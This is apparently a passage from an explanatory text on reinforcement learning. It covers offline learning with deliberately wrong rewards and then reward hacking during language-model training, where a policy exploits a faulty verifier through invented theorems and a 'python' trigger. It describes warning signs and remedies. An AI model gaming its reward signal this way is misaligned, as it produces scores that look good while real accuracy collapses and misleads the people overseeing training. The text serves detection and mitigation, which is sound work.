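In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that an agent learning offline, from fixed records, can learn a good policy even if its rewards are completely wrong. They replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward. In several tasks, the resulting agents outperformed the policies that had produced the data, and a few outperformed agents trained on the true reward.

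The explanation is that many of these algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they assign a low value to anything the data does not cover. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm in effect maximises the given reward while keeping the agent within the data in the long run. If every way of staying within the data is good, even a wrong reward leads to a good policy.

Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, shows how this can happen. Recording stops when the robot falls, so the data contains nothing about what comes next. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a wrong reward gives −0.5 for every step of hopping. Hopping forever has a return of −0.5/(1 − 0.99) = −50. If the lowest possible reward is −1, a pessimistic algorithm may value the unknown at −100. A robot that falls after 10 steps then has a predicted return of

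−0.5 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰)/0.01 − 0.99¹⁰ × 100 ≈ −95.

Staying upright looks better, even though every recorded reward is negative. If the algorithm treated a fall as the end of the task, with a value of zero afterwards, falling would have a return of about −5 and look far better than hopping. When Li and colleagues trained on wrong rewards, they removed the final transitions of these episodes from the data, so a fall led to states the data didn't cover instead of ending the task.

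They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, and the results depended on the data. Wrong rewards worked well where longer episodes were also better, as in most of the Hopper datasets. They also often worked on data from experts, because staying within such data means acting like an expert. They worked less well on data from a mixture of policies, which contained both good and bad ways to stay upright. In HalfCheetah, a running task where every episode has 1,000 steps, agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than copying the data.

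Results also depended on the algorithm. Two provably pessimistic algorithms generally did best with wrong rewards, while the popular CQL almost always failed with them on a walking task.

Robot-arm tasks gave similar results for a different reason. The recordings marked successful attempts as finished and cut off failed ones after 500 steps. The pessimistic algorithms treated a finished attempt as one that could stay at the goal forever, and a cut-off attempt as one leading to unknown states. They therefore often learned to succeed without any useful reward.

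Wrong rewards are still unsafe in online learning, where the agent gathers its own data. The agent can explore unfamiliar states, learn what happens there and exploit any rewards that the model overestimates. A reward model that correctly ranks the policies within a dataset may be badly wrong about policies that the agent can discover. Offline learning can also fail, even with the right reward, if the data are biased towards bad behaviour.

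The results also imply that an agent's good benchmark performance after offline training may depend little on its reward model. Li and colleagues recommend training the same algorithm on zero, random and negated rewards as a control. If the policy is just as good with those rewards, the benchmark is a poor test of the reward model.

### Warning signs and responses during training

The clearest warning sign is a score that rises while a trusted measure of success stays flat or falls. In the opening example, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.02 raises the average score from 0.70 to 0.77, but the share of right answers falls from 95% to 25%. If the trusted measure has passed its peak, the simplest response is to go back to the policy where it peaked.

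A short trial may end before the score and the true reward begin to diverge. In studies described by Gupta and Joshi, this divergence began after about 250 training steps in one case and about 450 in another.

The checks need to use the policy's current responses. In the opening example, a random sample of 100 answers taken before training has a 37% chance of containing no invented theorems. At β = 0.05, 13% of answers contain them, so a sample of 100 would almost certainly include several. It also helps to read the highest-scoring responses and to look for phrases or formats that are quickly becoming more common. If responses with one of these phrases or formats get high scores from the reward model but low scores from a trusted judge, the policy is probably exploiting an error.

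Comparing several reward models can reveal errors they don't share. If a second verifier gave the invented theorems 0.1 and right answers 0.7, the average score for the theorems would fall to 0.45 and right answers would score higher. If both verifiers had the same weakness, averaging their scores would not correct it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) argues more generally that estimating shared errors requires information from outside the group of models.

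Another response is to trust uncertain scores less. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to reverse the sign of a response's advantage. This equals the size of the advantage divided by the distance between the response's features and the group's average features. They then multiply the advantage by

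1 − ε/(that amount),

where ε sets how cautious to be. With ε = 0.1, an advantage of 0.5 at a distance of 2 has a margin of 0.25 and keeps 60% of its size. At a distance of 10 the margin is only 0.05 and the multiplier is −1, which reverses the update.

In tests on summarising and following instructions, this method beat the alternatives in most settings when scored by a separate reward model. It doesn't need extra reward models or the original training data. But it measures how easily a small change to the reward model would reverse the update, not whether the score is right. If the reward model is confidently wrong about invented theorems, they could still get nearly full weight.

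Occasional use of a trusted verifier can also help. Egashira and colleagues used the correct verifier on some training steps and the faulty one on the rest. When the fault had only stopped accuracy from rising, using the correct verifier on one step in ten restored most of the progress. With the "python" trigger, accuracy still collapsed at that rate, and the correct verifier was needed on every second step to prevent the collapse. The models often kept using the trigger words but learned to combine them with correct working.

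A more lasting remedy is to retrain the reward model on trusted scores for the policy's current responses, which also keeps the coverage factor low. In the opening example, invented theorems make up only 1% of the original data, so a model could fit that data well and still score them wrongly. At β = 0.02 they make up three-quarters of the policy's answers, so a new model trained on those answers would almost certainly learn that they are worthless.

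If new scores are too expensive, a designer can give more weight to the existing training examples that most resemble the policy's current responses. Ono and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind. Reweighting can't help with a kind of response that the old data doesn't contain. A retrained reward model may also have new errors for the policy to find, so the checks have to continue after each round.
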